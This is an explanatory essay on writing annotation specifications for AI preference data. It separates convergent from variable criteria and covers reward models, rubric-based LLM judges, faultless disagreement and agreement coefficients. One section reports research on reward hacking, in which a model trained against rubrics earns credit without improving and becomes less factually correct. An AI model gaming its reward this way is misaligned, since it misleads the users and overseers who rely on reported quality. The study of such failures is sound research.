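# Splitting annotation specifications into objective and subjective criteria with different agreement targets

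## How written criteria become preference data

Developers train chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of answering questions. A later stage, called post-training, shapes how it answers. Much of post-training relies on people reading the model's responses and recording which ones are better.

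Annotators work from an annotation specification, a written document that sets out what to judge (the criteria) and how to judge it. Some criteria have an answer that every careful annotator should reach, such as whether a date is right or a response keeps to a word limit. On others, such as whether a message is too blunt, competent people differ because they bring different habits and expectations. Specifications commonly contain both kinds, and the standard way of turning them into training data combines judgments on both into a single verdict.

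Take an invented case. A user asks for a message of at most 80 words to a landlord in Osaka, giving 31 March as the moving date. Three responses come back:

| Response | Moving date | Length | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 March | 72 words | friendly |
| B | 31 March | 78 words | very formal |
| C | wrong date | 104 words | formal |

C fails two criteria, and an annotator's opinion of its tone doesn't change that. The request doesn't favor A or B, so an annotator who prefers A for its warmth and another who prefers B because they think a landlord in Osaka would expect formality have both done the job properly.

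### From two responses to one label

The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, represents a preference dataset as a list of triples, each with a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. It warns that these labels are not ground truth in the way answers to mathematical problems are. Annotators make them under instructions, in a cultural setting and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree.

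*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, for which more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged just over 40,000 pairs of responses. Under the specification, which runs to several pages, annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They then compare the two responses on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and give their reason in a sentence or two. When comparing, they should consider helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and use length and complexity mostly to break ties.

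Although careful, this document mixes objective and subjective criteria. Annotators are to choose "slightly better" both when the difference is minor and when it is "a matter of personal preference", so a small formatting error and a difference of taste get the same rating.

Several annotators judge each pair, and the majority vote usually decides the label. With five annotators, three votes for A produce the same dataset entry as a unanimous vote. Wang and colleagues use a more refined rule. They collect three to five judgements per pair, scored from −3 to +3 with no zero, then average the three closest together and round the result. If five annotators give +1, +1, +2, −1 and −3, the rule averages the first three to 1.33, and the pair enters the dataset as +1, "Response 2 is slightly better". The two annotators who preferred Response 1 have no influence on that label.

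The NVIDIA team drops a pair when even the closest three judgements lie more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was overly subjective or that annotators missed something important. The filter therefore removes both legitimate disagreement, which is information about how people see the response, and mistakes that another look would probably fix. It also raises measured agreement, and the team credits it for part of the dataset's weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance).

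### From labels to scores

A training algorithm needs numbers, and a reward model supplies them. This is a model, usually a language model with an altered output layer, that learns from human judgements to score responses; its scores then train the AI system. The most common recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

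Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. Scores of 2 and 1 lead to the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

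A score therefore means little on its own. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the NVIDIA group, gives the example of a response that scores −14.5. Nobody can tell whether that is good without seeing the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that each response has one underlying quality and that disagreement is noise around it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which real preferences violate this assumption. Someone may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. Annotators also differ from one another, and we cannot tell from pairwise choices alone which types of annotator made them.

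The standard pipeline, as described in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), averages the annotators' individual choice probabilities into one pooled figure. A figure of 60% for some pair could mean that every annotator is unsure but leans slightly the same way, or that six in ten firmly prefer one option and four in ten firmly prefer the other. The reward model fits the same gap in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference". The result depends on whom the developer sampled and how the votes were combined.

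The developer then uses the reward model for reinforcement learning. The system writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the system from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some methods train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but they still pool different annotators' judgments.

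The effect of the labels can be large. In the HelpSteer3 work, Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct this way and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on the English-language judgements, but only to 69.8 with one trained on the multilingual judgements. The training prompts also differed, so the labels do not explain the whole gap. But the two reward models did respond differently to answer length. When the wrong answer in a test pair became longer, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

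### Rubrics and LLM judges

By 2026, many developers have added a second way to turn written criteria into a reward, which is to grade each response against a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. The grader is commonly an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the good properties present and the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight.

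The instructions to such a judge resemble a short annotation specification. *OPD Before RL* (2026) includes an example in which the judge receives the conversation and a list of criteria, and must assess the last response against each one. The instructions also specify that if a criterion contains "such as", the response need not include all the examples listed.

Recent systems mix several sources of reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, its developers replaced the conventional reward model, which returns only a score, with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which reasons in writing before it grades. They report needing only a small, varied set of human annotations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mix of automatic checks, rubrics applied by a judge, and generative reward models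 calibrated to human judgements. Some developers still use human comparisons. The generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for instance, learned from HelpSteer3 and a public collection of users' votes between chatbots.

A rubric at least lists its criteria separately, but how the judgements are combined into a reward varies, even within one family of models. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's reward model judged each principle separately and then gave an overall score, which alone served as the reward. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company switched to the mean of the per-rubric scores. The second method is easier to audit, but it would still combine the scores for the date and the tone of a letter to a landlord into one number. And when a single judge answers yes or no to "the tone is suitable", the answer doesn't show that people would have disagreed.

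A system can also learn to satisfy a rubric without getting better. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and scientific questions and compared its LLM judge with a panel of three stronger ones. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. The most common cause, accounting for about a third of the wrong credits across all their runs, was that the response met only one part of a two-part criterion. A single criterion such as "accurate and suitably polite" is open to the same error.

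A strong judge removed most of these errors. Yet judges who used the rubric then preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct and less concise. The rubrics rewarded including content far more than avoiding mistakes, so a gain on one kind of criterion could hide a loss on another.

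### One label, several reasons

The same concealment happens in an ordinary preference pair. Suppose an annotator prefers A to C because C has the wrong date, and prefers A to B because B is too stiff for her taste. The dataset records both preferences in the same form, so the reward model treats the factual error and the matter of taste as the same kind of evidence that A is better. Now suppose a colleague prefers both B and C to A because he wants formality. Preferring B is legitimate, but preferring C is an error because C gives the landlord the wrong date, and the label doesn't mark it as one.

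The short justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference give a mix of reasons for annotators' preferences. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found terms about correctness in 49.4%, coherence and clarity in 49.5%, and length in 31.2%. The true shares are probably higher, since a fixed word list misses many other phrasings. A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on the resulting pairs without these justifications.

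The RLBFF paper points out that a judgement of "good" or "bad" without a named principle rests on an unknown combination of principles. On some forums, for example, the most popular comment is the funniest one, while on a mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract individual principles, such as clarity or accuracy, from annotators' written feedback, and kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had raised something very similar. This left about 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles. The filter was deliberately strict, so the figure exaggerates how much annotators differ, but people who judge the same response clearly often have different things in mind.

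Mixing objective and subjective criteria seems to affect the reward model too. For programming tasks, the HelpSteer3 specification told annotators to weigh comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those judgements picked the better answer in 54.8% of the coding items on JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts, against 66.7% for one trained only on science and mathematics judgements. The NVIDIA team suspects that the stylistic criteria are the reason, which is plausible, but it did not test this by separating the labels.

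The proposal is to separate convergent criteria from variable ones in the specification, before anyone annotates. Annotators should reach the same answer on a convergent criterion, so someone investigates and resolves any disagreement. A variable criterion allows competent annotators to differ, and the dataset records and keeps their differences. Each criterion has its own agreement target, which is the level and kind of agreement its labels must show before the developer accepts them. The labels stay separate on their way into training.

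Parts of this approach already exist. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report that the developers of Step-Audio-R1.5, a spoken-dialogue system, use rubrics for criteria such as required content and preference comparisons for tone and naturalness. They also suggest that multilingual rubrics should separate universal properties, such as factual accuracy, from local ones, such as formality, and they cite Japanese honorifics as a case where a standard from another language will not apply. For the message to Osaka, the date and the word limit would be convergent criteria, and an annotator who passed C on either would need correcting. Suitable tone would be a variable criterion, and if annotators split between A and B, the dataset would record that split as the answer.

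## What makes a criterion objective or subjective

The criteria for the message to Osaka were easy to sort because the date and the word limit had right answers and the tone did not. Many criteria in real specifications are harder to classify. The labels "objective" and "subjective" often add to the confusion, because people use "objective" for at least three different properties.

### Three meanings of "objective"

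Sometimes "objective" means that a fact settles the question. Canberra is the capital of Australia, whatever anyone believes. If three out of five annotators accept "Sydney", the majority is wrong, and if all five accept it, they agree perfectly on a false label. This may be a problem in preference data. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compares annotators who looked for specific errors with annotators who scored overall quality, and finds that the overall scores under-represent factual mistakes. So a panel could agree on which response is better without noticing that the preferred response is false.

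"Objective" can also mean that a rule determines the answer. If a request sets an 80-word limit for a message to a landlord, a 104-word message breaks it, even though the number 80 is arbitrary and users asked to choose a length would disagree widely. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, class word counts as "manifest content", which anyone can observe on the surface, and treat disagreement about them as error. Counting words still requires a small rule or two, such as whether "move-out" is one word or two.

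With enough rules, a specification's author can get annotators to agree on almost anything, but the labels may then stop measuring the intended concept. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at UCLA who sorted television shows into categories of violence and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Their labels were consistent but no longer measured what most people mean by violence.

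Finally, wide agreement doesn't make a judgement objective, though people call a judgement objective when hardly anyone disputes it. Nearly every annotator would find three exclamation marks jarring in a message of condolence, but no fact or rule forbids them, so an annotator who likes them is unusual, not mistaken. The linguist Peter Lasersohn (2005) makes this point in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*. "This chili is tasty" doesn't become objectively true because the few people who ever consider it happen to agree. And if Mary has ridden a roller coaster and hated it, John can't show her that it is fun by citing a survey of other people's opinions.

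Dataset builders often rely on agreement anyway. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots know when to apply a user's stored preferences, keeps only the items on which three annotators were unanimous. The dropped items include cases where some annotators found a distinctive format readable and others found it out of place in formal communication. Dropping them makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear errors. But the remaining items still depend partly on what counts as an inappropriate tone, which is a matter of opinion even when all three annotators agree.

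Low agreement does not show that a criterion is subjective, because a hard calculation and a question of taste can both split a panel 60 to 40. Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, simulates ten annotators, divided into two groups by background, who label 1,000 items. He separately varies how often they make mistakes and how often the right label depends on their group. When he trains a classifier on the majority labels, its accuracy falls as the task gets harder, but this relationship weakens as the task gets more subjective. The usual score therefore mixes the effects of difficulty and subjectivity.

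A criterion is convergent when a fact or a rule settles the answer. Developers can use annotator agreement to find criteria to check, but agreement alone can't establish whether a criterion is convergent.

### Faultless disagreement

Philosophers have studied a closely related question under the name "faultless disagreement". The standard definition comes from the philosopher Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper he read to the Aristotelian Society in London in 2003. It has two conditions:

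1. One person believes a proposition and another believes its negation.
2. Neither of them has made a mistake.

In one of his examples, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the two painters' work well and have thought about the question enough. They may both have exactly the view they ought to have, so that it would be a mistake for either to change her mind.

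Kölbel connects this to what people do when they disagree. If two people differ on how many others are in the room, they assume that somebody miscounted, and they count again if it matters. If they differ on whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume that anyone made a mistake. Kölbel also considers the philosopher Huw Price's argument that a community which treated every disagreement as a mere difference of opinion would lose something valuable, because believing that one side must be wrong gives people a reason to argue, and in arguing they share evidence and catch each other's errors. Kölbel accepts this, but thinks the most sensible system treats disagreement as a sign of error on some subjects and leaves room for faultless disagreement on others. A specification that separates convergent from variable criteria makes much the same distinction for annotators.

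Lasersohn offers a more formal version. In his theory, the truth of a sentence can depend on a judge as well as on the time and the state of the world. Changing the judge never alters whether the chili contains pork, but it can alter whether the chili is tasty. The same idea carries over to annotation. If correct(x, u) is the correct answer for response x with annotator u as judge, a criterion is convergent when

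correct(x, u) = correct(x, v)

for every response x and every pair of informed annotators u and v. The formula concerns the correct answers, which may differ from the answers the annotators actually give.

A criterion is convergent if, when two informed annotators differ, one of them must have the wrong answer. Otherwise, it is variable. Informed annotators have read the prompt, the response and the specification, have the reference material they need, and understand the question in the same way.

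People can still make mistakes when judging variable criteria. Kölbel imagines Bob, who thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. Another look at a photograph might change his mind. Similarly, an annotator who calls a message too casual after reading only its first line has made a mistake, even though tone is a matter of taste. Basile argues that when annotators' opinions diverge on a highly subjective task, all the opinions are correct. That is reasonable for considered opinions, but Kraus and Kroll point out that a label may also come from a slip or a misreading.

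The wording of a question also affects whose standard applies. Lasersohn observes that when John asks Mary on a roller coaster, "Is this fun?", he wants to know whether she is enjoying it. When Mary asks him whether the merry-go-round was fun for their two-year-old, the answer depends on the child's enjoyment, and John can get it wrong. Similarly, an annotator asked "Is this explanation clear?" is likely to apply their own standard, while "Could a typical twelve-year-old follow this explanation?" is about someone else's understanding. Two annotators who disagree on the second question are making conflicting predictions, and testing the explanation on a few twelve-year-olds could show which is right.

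### Objections to the idea

Faultless disagreement may be impossible. Kölbel himself sets out the argument:

1. A believes p, and B believes not-p.
2. If p is true, B believes something untrue.
3. If p is not true, A believes something untrue.
4. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
5. So A or B has made a mistake.

Kölbel responds by revising step 4, so that a mistake means believing something untrue from one's own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then both be right, but people who disagree about the number of chairs still can't, because their perspectives must agree on such matters. He rejects the simpler idea that "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse". Someone who believes on Monday that Matisse is better, then studies the paintings and changes her mind on Wednesday, can say that her earlier belief was wrong, even though she did prefer Matisse on Monday.

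In *Faultless or Disagreement*, the philosopher Andrea Iacona accepts the argument and denies that any dispute is both faultless and a disagreement. In his example, two wine connoisseurs buy a Barolo and a Barbaresco at €100 each, and each prefers a different bottle. They try briefly to persuade each other, then change the subject. Neither is wrong, but they don't really disagree, because they are only reporting what they like. Then a friend tries the Barolo and declares it no better than his own boxed wine, which cost €0.99. Now the connoisseurs argue, because they think anyone with enough experience of wine would agree with them. This is a real disagreement, and somebody is wrong. "This is better" can express a personal liking or a claim about what a normal or ideal judge would find. Listeners can't always tell which is meant, and sometimes the speaker hasn't decided.

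Iacona's distinction is useful whether or not he is right about the philosophy. "Which message is better?" leaves annotators to choose between the two readings. Asking either "Which would you send?" or "Which would most landlords prefer to receive?" removes that choice.

Another objection concerns the word "fault". Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that in some of these cases one side believes something false, and the disagreement is faultless only because both sides followed the proper norms for forming beliefs. Careful people with good evidence sometimes reach opposite conclusions about plain facts. The test is therefore whether one annotator must have the wrong *answer*. If the test were whether one of them must have been careless, every difficult factual question would count as a matter of taste.

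Philosophers haven't settled the debate. *Varieties of disagreement and predicates of taste* defends contextualism, the view that the meaning of "tasty" depends on the context, and argues that its critics rely on too narrow an idea of disagreement. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* objects to relativists such as Kölbel that a faultless disagreement never obliges either party to reconsider, so it lacks the significance we expect disagreements to have. This matters for annotation because if neither annotator has a reason to change her answer, adjudication, which replaces their answers with one final label, has nothing to correct. Kölbel, Lasersohn and Iacona could all accept this about the two connoisseurs, even though they disagree about whether the connoisseurs contradict each other.

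The test is hard to apply in practice, and a list of subjective words isn't enough. Lasersohn looked for a straightforward linguistic test for such words and didn't find one. In *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, Davies (2021) argues against the common assumption that faultless disagreement requires a special kind of word. In three experiments reported in *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion*, Kaiser and Wang found that the structure of a sentence affects how subjective it seems, even when the basic information stays the same.

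Ordinary people can apply the test to clear cases. Solt (2015), in *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales*, showed 91 people short dialogues containing comparisons, such as whether Frank is shorter than Jimmy or one pair of sneakers is uglier than another. They chose between "only one can be right" and "a matter of opinion". Their answers for 35 adjectives fell into three groups. People treated disputes about words like "tall" and "expensive" as factual and disputes about words like "tasty" and "beautiful" as matters of opinion. Their answers were mixed for words like "clean", "sharp" and "hard".

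However, irrelevant considerations also influence people's answers. *Arguing with experts* (Kaiser and Rudin, 2021) describes an earlier study in which participants were more willing to say that both sides could be right about blue cheese, which divides people, than about chocolate, which most people like. They were treating the popular opinion as the correct one. In the paper's own experiment, 84 people rated disputes on a six-point scale from "one of the two people is wrong" to "both people can be right". Those who thought that experts' opinions on wine were more valid than other people's rated disputes over wine about one point lower. For art, the gap was about 1.6 points.

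A developer who polls the team on whether a criterion is subjective will therefore partly measure how popular a view is and how much the team respects experts. It is better to require anyone who says that one of the disagreeing annotators must be wrong to name the mistake, either a fact the annotator got wrong or a rule she misapplied.

### Missing information and several valid perspectives

The test assumes that both annotators are answering the same question about the same thing. Often they aren't, because the item leaves something out. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, distinguish two reasons why a single input can receive different judgements. An input is *ambiguous* when information is missing and readers fill the gap in different ways. It is *polyphonic* when it supports several valid perspectives, and *monophonic* when it supports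 only one. The two properties are independent, which gives four combinations. Khurana and colleagues illustrate them with the task of deciding whether a text is hate speech:

| | One valid perspective | Several valid perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough information** | An open call to exclude a group from society | "I hate boomers": the meaning is clear, but people differ on whether boomers can be targets of hate speech |
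| **Information missing** | A threat to "take out" someone or something, using a word that may be a slur or may refer to a dog | "Wow, they are such a great community": it may be sarcastic, and if it is, people may differ on how bad it is |

Developers should handle each combination differently. Items in the top left need one label. For items in the top right, the dataset should keep the different answers. Annotators need more context for items in the bottom left, and if nobody can supply it, they should label each reading separately. Items in the bottom right need both treatments, starting with the missing context, because nobody can tell how much annotators' perspectives really differ until they have it.

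The choice between messages A and B for the landlord in Osaka probably belongs in the bottom right. The request doesn't mention how well the user knows the landlord. If annotators learned that the two had been friendly for ten years, some who chose the very formal message B might switch to A. Part of the original disagreement was only apparent, because one side had pictured a stranger and the other a friend. In Lasersohn's example of the same thing, John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor", but they haven't contradicted each other because "I" refers to a different person each time. Any disagreement that remains once everyone knows about the ten years is a real difference in taste.

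Annotators can disagree because the specification leaves out a case. Khurana and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Annotators who label names may mark "Berlin" as a place or as an organisation, and neither has misread the sentence. The guidelines should have said how to label city names that stand for governments. Adding that rule would end the disagreement without discarding anyone's perspective.

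Older schemes can blur the difference. Kraus and Kroll place a class they call "latent pattern content" between manifest and fully subjective content. It covers tasks that guidelines can define well but that still produce reasonable disagreement. Their example is an image whose contents are unclear. They treat such disagreement as signal that researchers should preserve. But a sharper photograph might resolve disagreement about the image, whereas more detail would not make everyone agree on what language is sexist.

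Few researchers have tested whether AI systems can tell the two apart. Khurana and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on modelling subjective judgements and found none that explicitly evaluated whether a model recognises which kind of subjectivity an input contains. Their survey is only indicative, but it suggests that developers can't yet rely much on a model to make this distinction.

### Hard cases

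Whether the moving date is wrong is a question of fact. How serious the error is is harder to judge, because seriousness combines several things, such as how far off the date is, how likely the user is to notice and what the consequences would be. Solt identifies this as one of two sources of subjectivity, since people can agree on every component and still weight them differently. In an example she cites, two people disagree about which of two others is healthier because one gives more weight to the heart and the other to the immune system. A developer can set the weights by rule, for instance by counting any error that would make the user miss a deadline as major. Without such a rule, the seriousness of an error is a variable criterion.

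**Is an explanation clear?** The answer depends on the reader. This illustrates Solt's other source of subjectivity, that some properties require somebody to experience them. An expert may find a proof clear that loses a beginner, and neither is wrong about their own experience. If the specification names the intended reader, the question has an answer, although annotators may be poor at predicting what that reader would understand.

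**Is a reply harmful?** Answering this can involve facts, such as whether a reply gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and values, such as whether a user's need for information justifies some risk. Treating the values question as a variable criterion doesn't require denying that moral facts exist. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realism, the view that such facts exist, can allow for faultless disagreement in the sense that both sides have reasoned properly. A realist would still answer "yes" to the test, since one side must be wrong, but the developer has no agreed way to find out which. For annotation, that is a good enough reason to keep both answers. A developer with a safety policy may instead want one consistent decision. It can then tell annotators to apply the policy whether or not they agree with it. This prescriptive instruction makes the criterion convergent by rule.

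**Is a disputed historical claim correct?** Nobody knows who fired the first shot at Lexington in April 1775, but somebody did. If one annotator accepts "the British fired first" and another marks it false, one of them is wrong, and adjudication can't settle which. The criterion works better if annotators judge whether the response matches the surviving evidence. Then both should fault a response that presents either version as established. Judging the claim "The Treaty of Versailles was too harsh" depends partly on what the treaty did to Germany, which more documents would help establish, and partly on what the reader thinks a defeated country deserves.

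"Be concise" and "at most 80 words" ask for different things, not for looser and stricter versions of the same thing. Solt, following the linguist Christopher Kennedy, separates disagreement about where a threshold lies from disagreement about the order of things on a scale. People can reasonably differ on whether Anna is tall, but measurement settles whether she is taller than Berta. Word count is like height. Message A, at 72 words, is shorter than message B, at 78, and a limit of 80 fixes the threshold. Conciseness depends on how much a text conveys as well as on its length, so a 60-word message that leaves out the moving date is shorter than A but not more concise. Replacing "concise" with a word limit makes the criterion convergent by changing what annotators measure. That is fine if the user set the limit, but if the developer's concern is padding, it repeats the UCLA mistake on a smaller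 scale.

### Dividing a mixed criterion

All five cases contain something that annotators can check and something on which they may differ. The best treatment is usually to split the criterion and collect a separate answer for each part:

| Mixed criterion | Convergent part | Variable part |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the factual error? | Is there an error, and would relying on it make the user miss the moving date? | How much should it count against the response? |
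| Is the explanation clear? | Does it define each technical term at first use? | How easy did you find it to follow? |
| Is the reply harmful? | Does it give a dose above the maximum in the reference guide? | Is the remaining risk acceptable, given the benefit to the user? |
| Is the historical account right? | Does it match the evidence and mark what historians haven't settled? | Does it give each interpretation fair emphasis? |
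| Is the response concise? | Is it within 80 words? | Is there anything you would cut? |

It is still worth asking annotators to judge the whole explanation, even if their answers vary, because an explanation can define every term and still baffle the reader. A checkable question belongs in the specification only if users would have a reason to care about the answer, not merely because annotators tend to agree on it.

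Some criteria are hard to break into smaller parts. An annotator may find a joke funny without being able to list what makes it so, and asking whether it made her laugh works better than giving her a checklist of comic devices. Kraus and Kroll warn against exhaustively defining concepts like this, which most people understand but few could define precisely. They recommend relying on annotators' ordinary understanding and accepting that reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

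### A sorting procedure

The sorting itself needs checking. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, a language model labelled preference pairs by several attributes, including how objective they were. People who checked a sample of 500 accepted 87.4% of the objectivity labels, compared with 96.2% of the labels for the type of task. A model can make a first pass, but a person should review the result, using a few real responses for each criterion:

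1. **Check that annotators have the same question and enough information.** Rewrite vague wording, name the intended reader if there is one, and supply missing context.
2. **Imagine two informed annotators who still differ, and ask whether one must have the wrong answer.** Anyone who says yes has to name the fact or rule that settles it. Past agreement doesn't count as a reason.
3. **If a fact settles it, mark the criterion convergent** and state which source annotators should consult. Let them answer "cannot be determined" when the evidence runs out.
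4. **If a rule settles it, mark the criterion convergent** and write the rule down. Then try it on a few odd examples to see whether it still measures what the developer cares about.
5. **If nothing settles it, mark the criterion variable** and keep the different answers. Continue to correct slips, such as an annotator who rated the wrong response.
6. **If the answer is "partly", split the criterion** and put each part through the procedure again.
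7. **If the reviewers can't agree on where a criterion belongs, leave it unsorted** until a trial with several annotators per item, some of whom judge the same items twice, gives them more to go on.

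## What agreement coefficients measure and what a target can require

When several annotators judge the same items in a trial, most teams summarize the labels as one agreement figure per criterion. That figure is easy to misread because skill and taste are not the only things that affect how often annotators agree.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators, working separately, check 100 responses against an 80-word limit:

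| | Second annotator: pass | Second annotator: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: pass** | 60 | 5 |
| **First annotator: fail** | 5 | 30 |

Raw agreement, po, is the share of items to which both gave the same label. Here it is (60 + 30)/100 = 0.90.

Some of those matches would have occurred even if neither annotator had counted a word. Each of them passed 65 responses. Two people handing out passes at random at that rate would both pass 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of the responses and both fail 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%, so they would agree on 54.5%. This is the expected agreement, pe. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually filled:

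kappa = (po − pe)/(1 − pe) = (0.90 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545) = 0.78

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Annotators who agree less often than chance get a negative value.

Raw agreement figures for different criteria aren't comparable without a correction for chance agreement. As Artstein and Poesio point out in their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, annotators choosing at random would agree half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three.

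Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense on an ordered scale. If one annotator rates an error 4 out of 5 for seriousness, a colleague who says 5 is much closer to her than one who says 1. Weighted kappa takes this into account by giving each pair of ratings a penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty)/(average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is 1 when two annotators give ratings of 4 and 5, and 4 when they give 1 and 5. With quadratic weights, the penalties are 1 and 16. The 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference is a weighted kappa, so it includes partial credit for near misses.

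### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa only works for two annotators who have both labelled everything. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed a more flexible coefficient from the 1960s onwards. Krippendorff (1992), in *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis*, gives its general form:

alpha = 1 − Do/De

Do is the average disagreement between two labels of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between any two labels in the whole pool. In the word-limit example, the annotators disagree on 10 items in 100, so Do = 0.10. The pool has 200 labels, 130 passes and 70 fails, so De = (2 × 130 × 70)/(200 × 199) = 0.457. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.457 = 0.78, almost the same as kappa.

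Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and the developer can define how far apart two labels are. That definition can greatly change the result. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how each of 40 newspaper articles about an election portrayed the challenger, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3). Alpha was 0.76 with the ratings treated as an ordered scale and 0.48 with them treated as four unrelated categories, because most of the disagreements were by only one step.

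Krippendorff shows that when two annotators assign unordered labels, alpha equals an older coefficient, Scott's pi, with a correction for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing a coefficient, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa in this case, which isn't quite right. Pi and alpha estimate chance agreement from the annotators' pooled labels, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own pass rate.

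The ten disagreements about the word limit could all run the same way, with the first annotator passing ten responses that the second failed, perhaps because only the second counted the greeting. Alpha would not change, but kappa would rise from 0.780 to 0.783 because it attributes part of the difference in pass rates to chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw in kappa, since a systematic difference between annotators is evidence that the labels are unreliable. Artstein and Poesio also prefer pooled coefficients for checking reliability, but they find that the choice rarely matters much in practice and matters less as the number of annotators grows.

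More importantly, neither coefficient distinguishes ten disagreements in one direction from five in each direction. The first pattern suggests a missing rule about greetings and the second suggests ordinary slips, so someone has to look at the table as well as the coefficient.

### Rare labels

Now suppose that nearly every response keeps to the limit. Both annotators pass 94 responses and both fail 1. The second annotator alone fails 3, and the first alone fails 2. Raw agreement rises to 95%. But the first annotator passes 97 responses and the second passes 96, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.97 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.9324. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324)/(1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26.

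Artstein and Poesio show that this apparent paradox has a sensible interpretation. When one label is rare, kappa roughly equals the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. Here the first annotator failed three responses and the second failed four, with only one in common. The 94 easy passes hide the fact that the two annotators can't reliably identify over-long responses.

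The effect also makes it risky to compare coefficients from different samples. Two annotators who each catch 90% of over-long responses and wrongly fail 2% of the rest, with independent mistakes, would get a kappa of about 0.80 if 35% of the responses are too long. With the same accuracy, they would get about 0.42 if only 2% are too long.

Real datasets show the same pattern. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya et al., 2026), pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria and students' reviews of each other's proposals on 24. On some criteria, more than 90% of the scores were identical. For the group of review criteria covering "additional points", raw agreement (with partial credit for near misses) was 0.98, but alpha was −0.01. Rating scales have a similar problem when nearly all items deserve about the same score. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating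 Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored AI-written justifications from 0 to 10. For coherence, 92% of paired scores were within a point of each other, but alpha was −0.043.

Zyska and colleagues conclude that the coefficients can mislead on such lopsided data and that raw agreement is more informative. Artstein and Poesio think the low coefficient is justified, because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. Both positions make sense for different purposes. Raw agreement is a fair guide to how many labels are likely to be right. But a specification usually includes a criterion such as "contains no dangerous advice" to catch the few responses that violate it, and for that purpose the coefficient is the better measure, because it reflects how well annotators can tell those responses from the rest.

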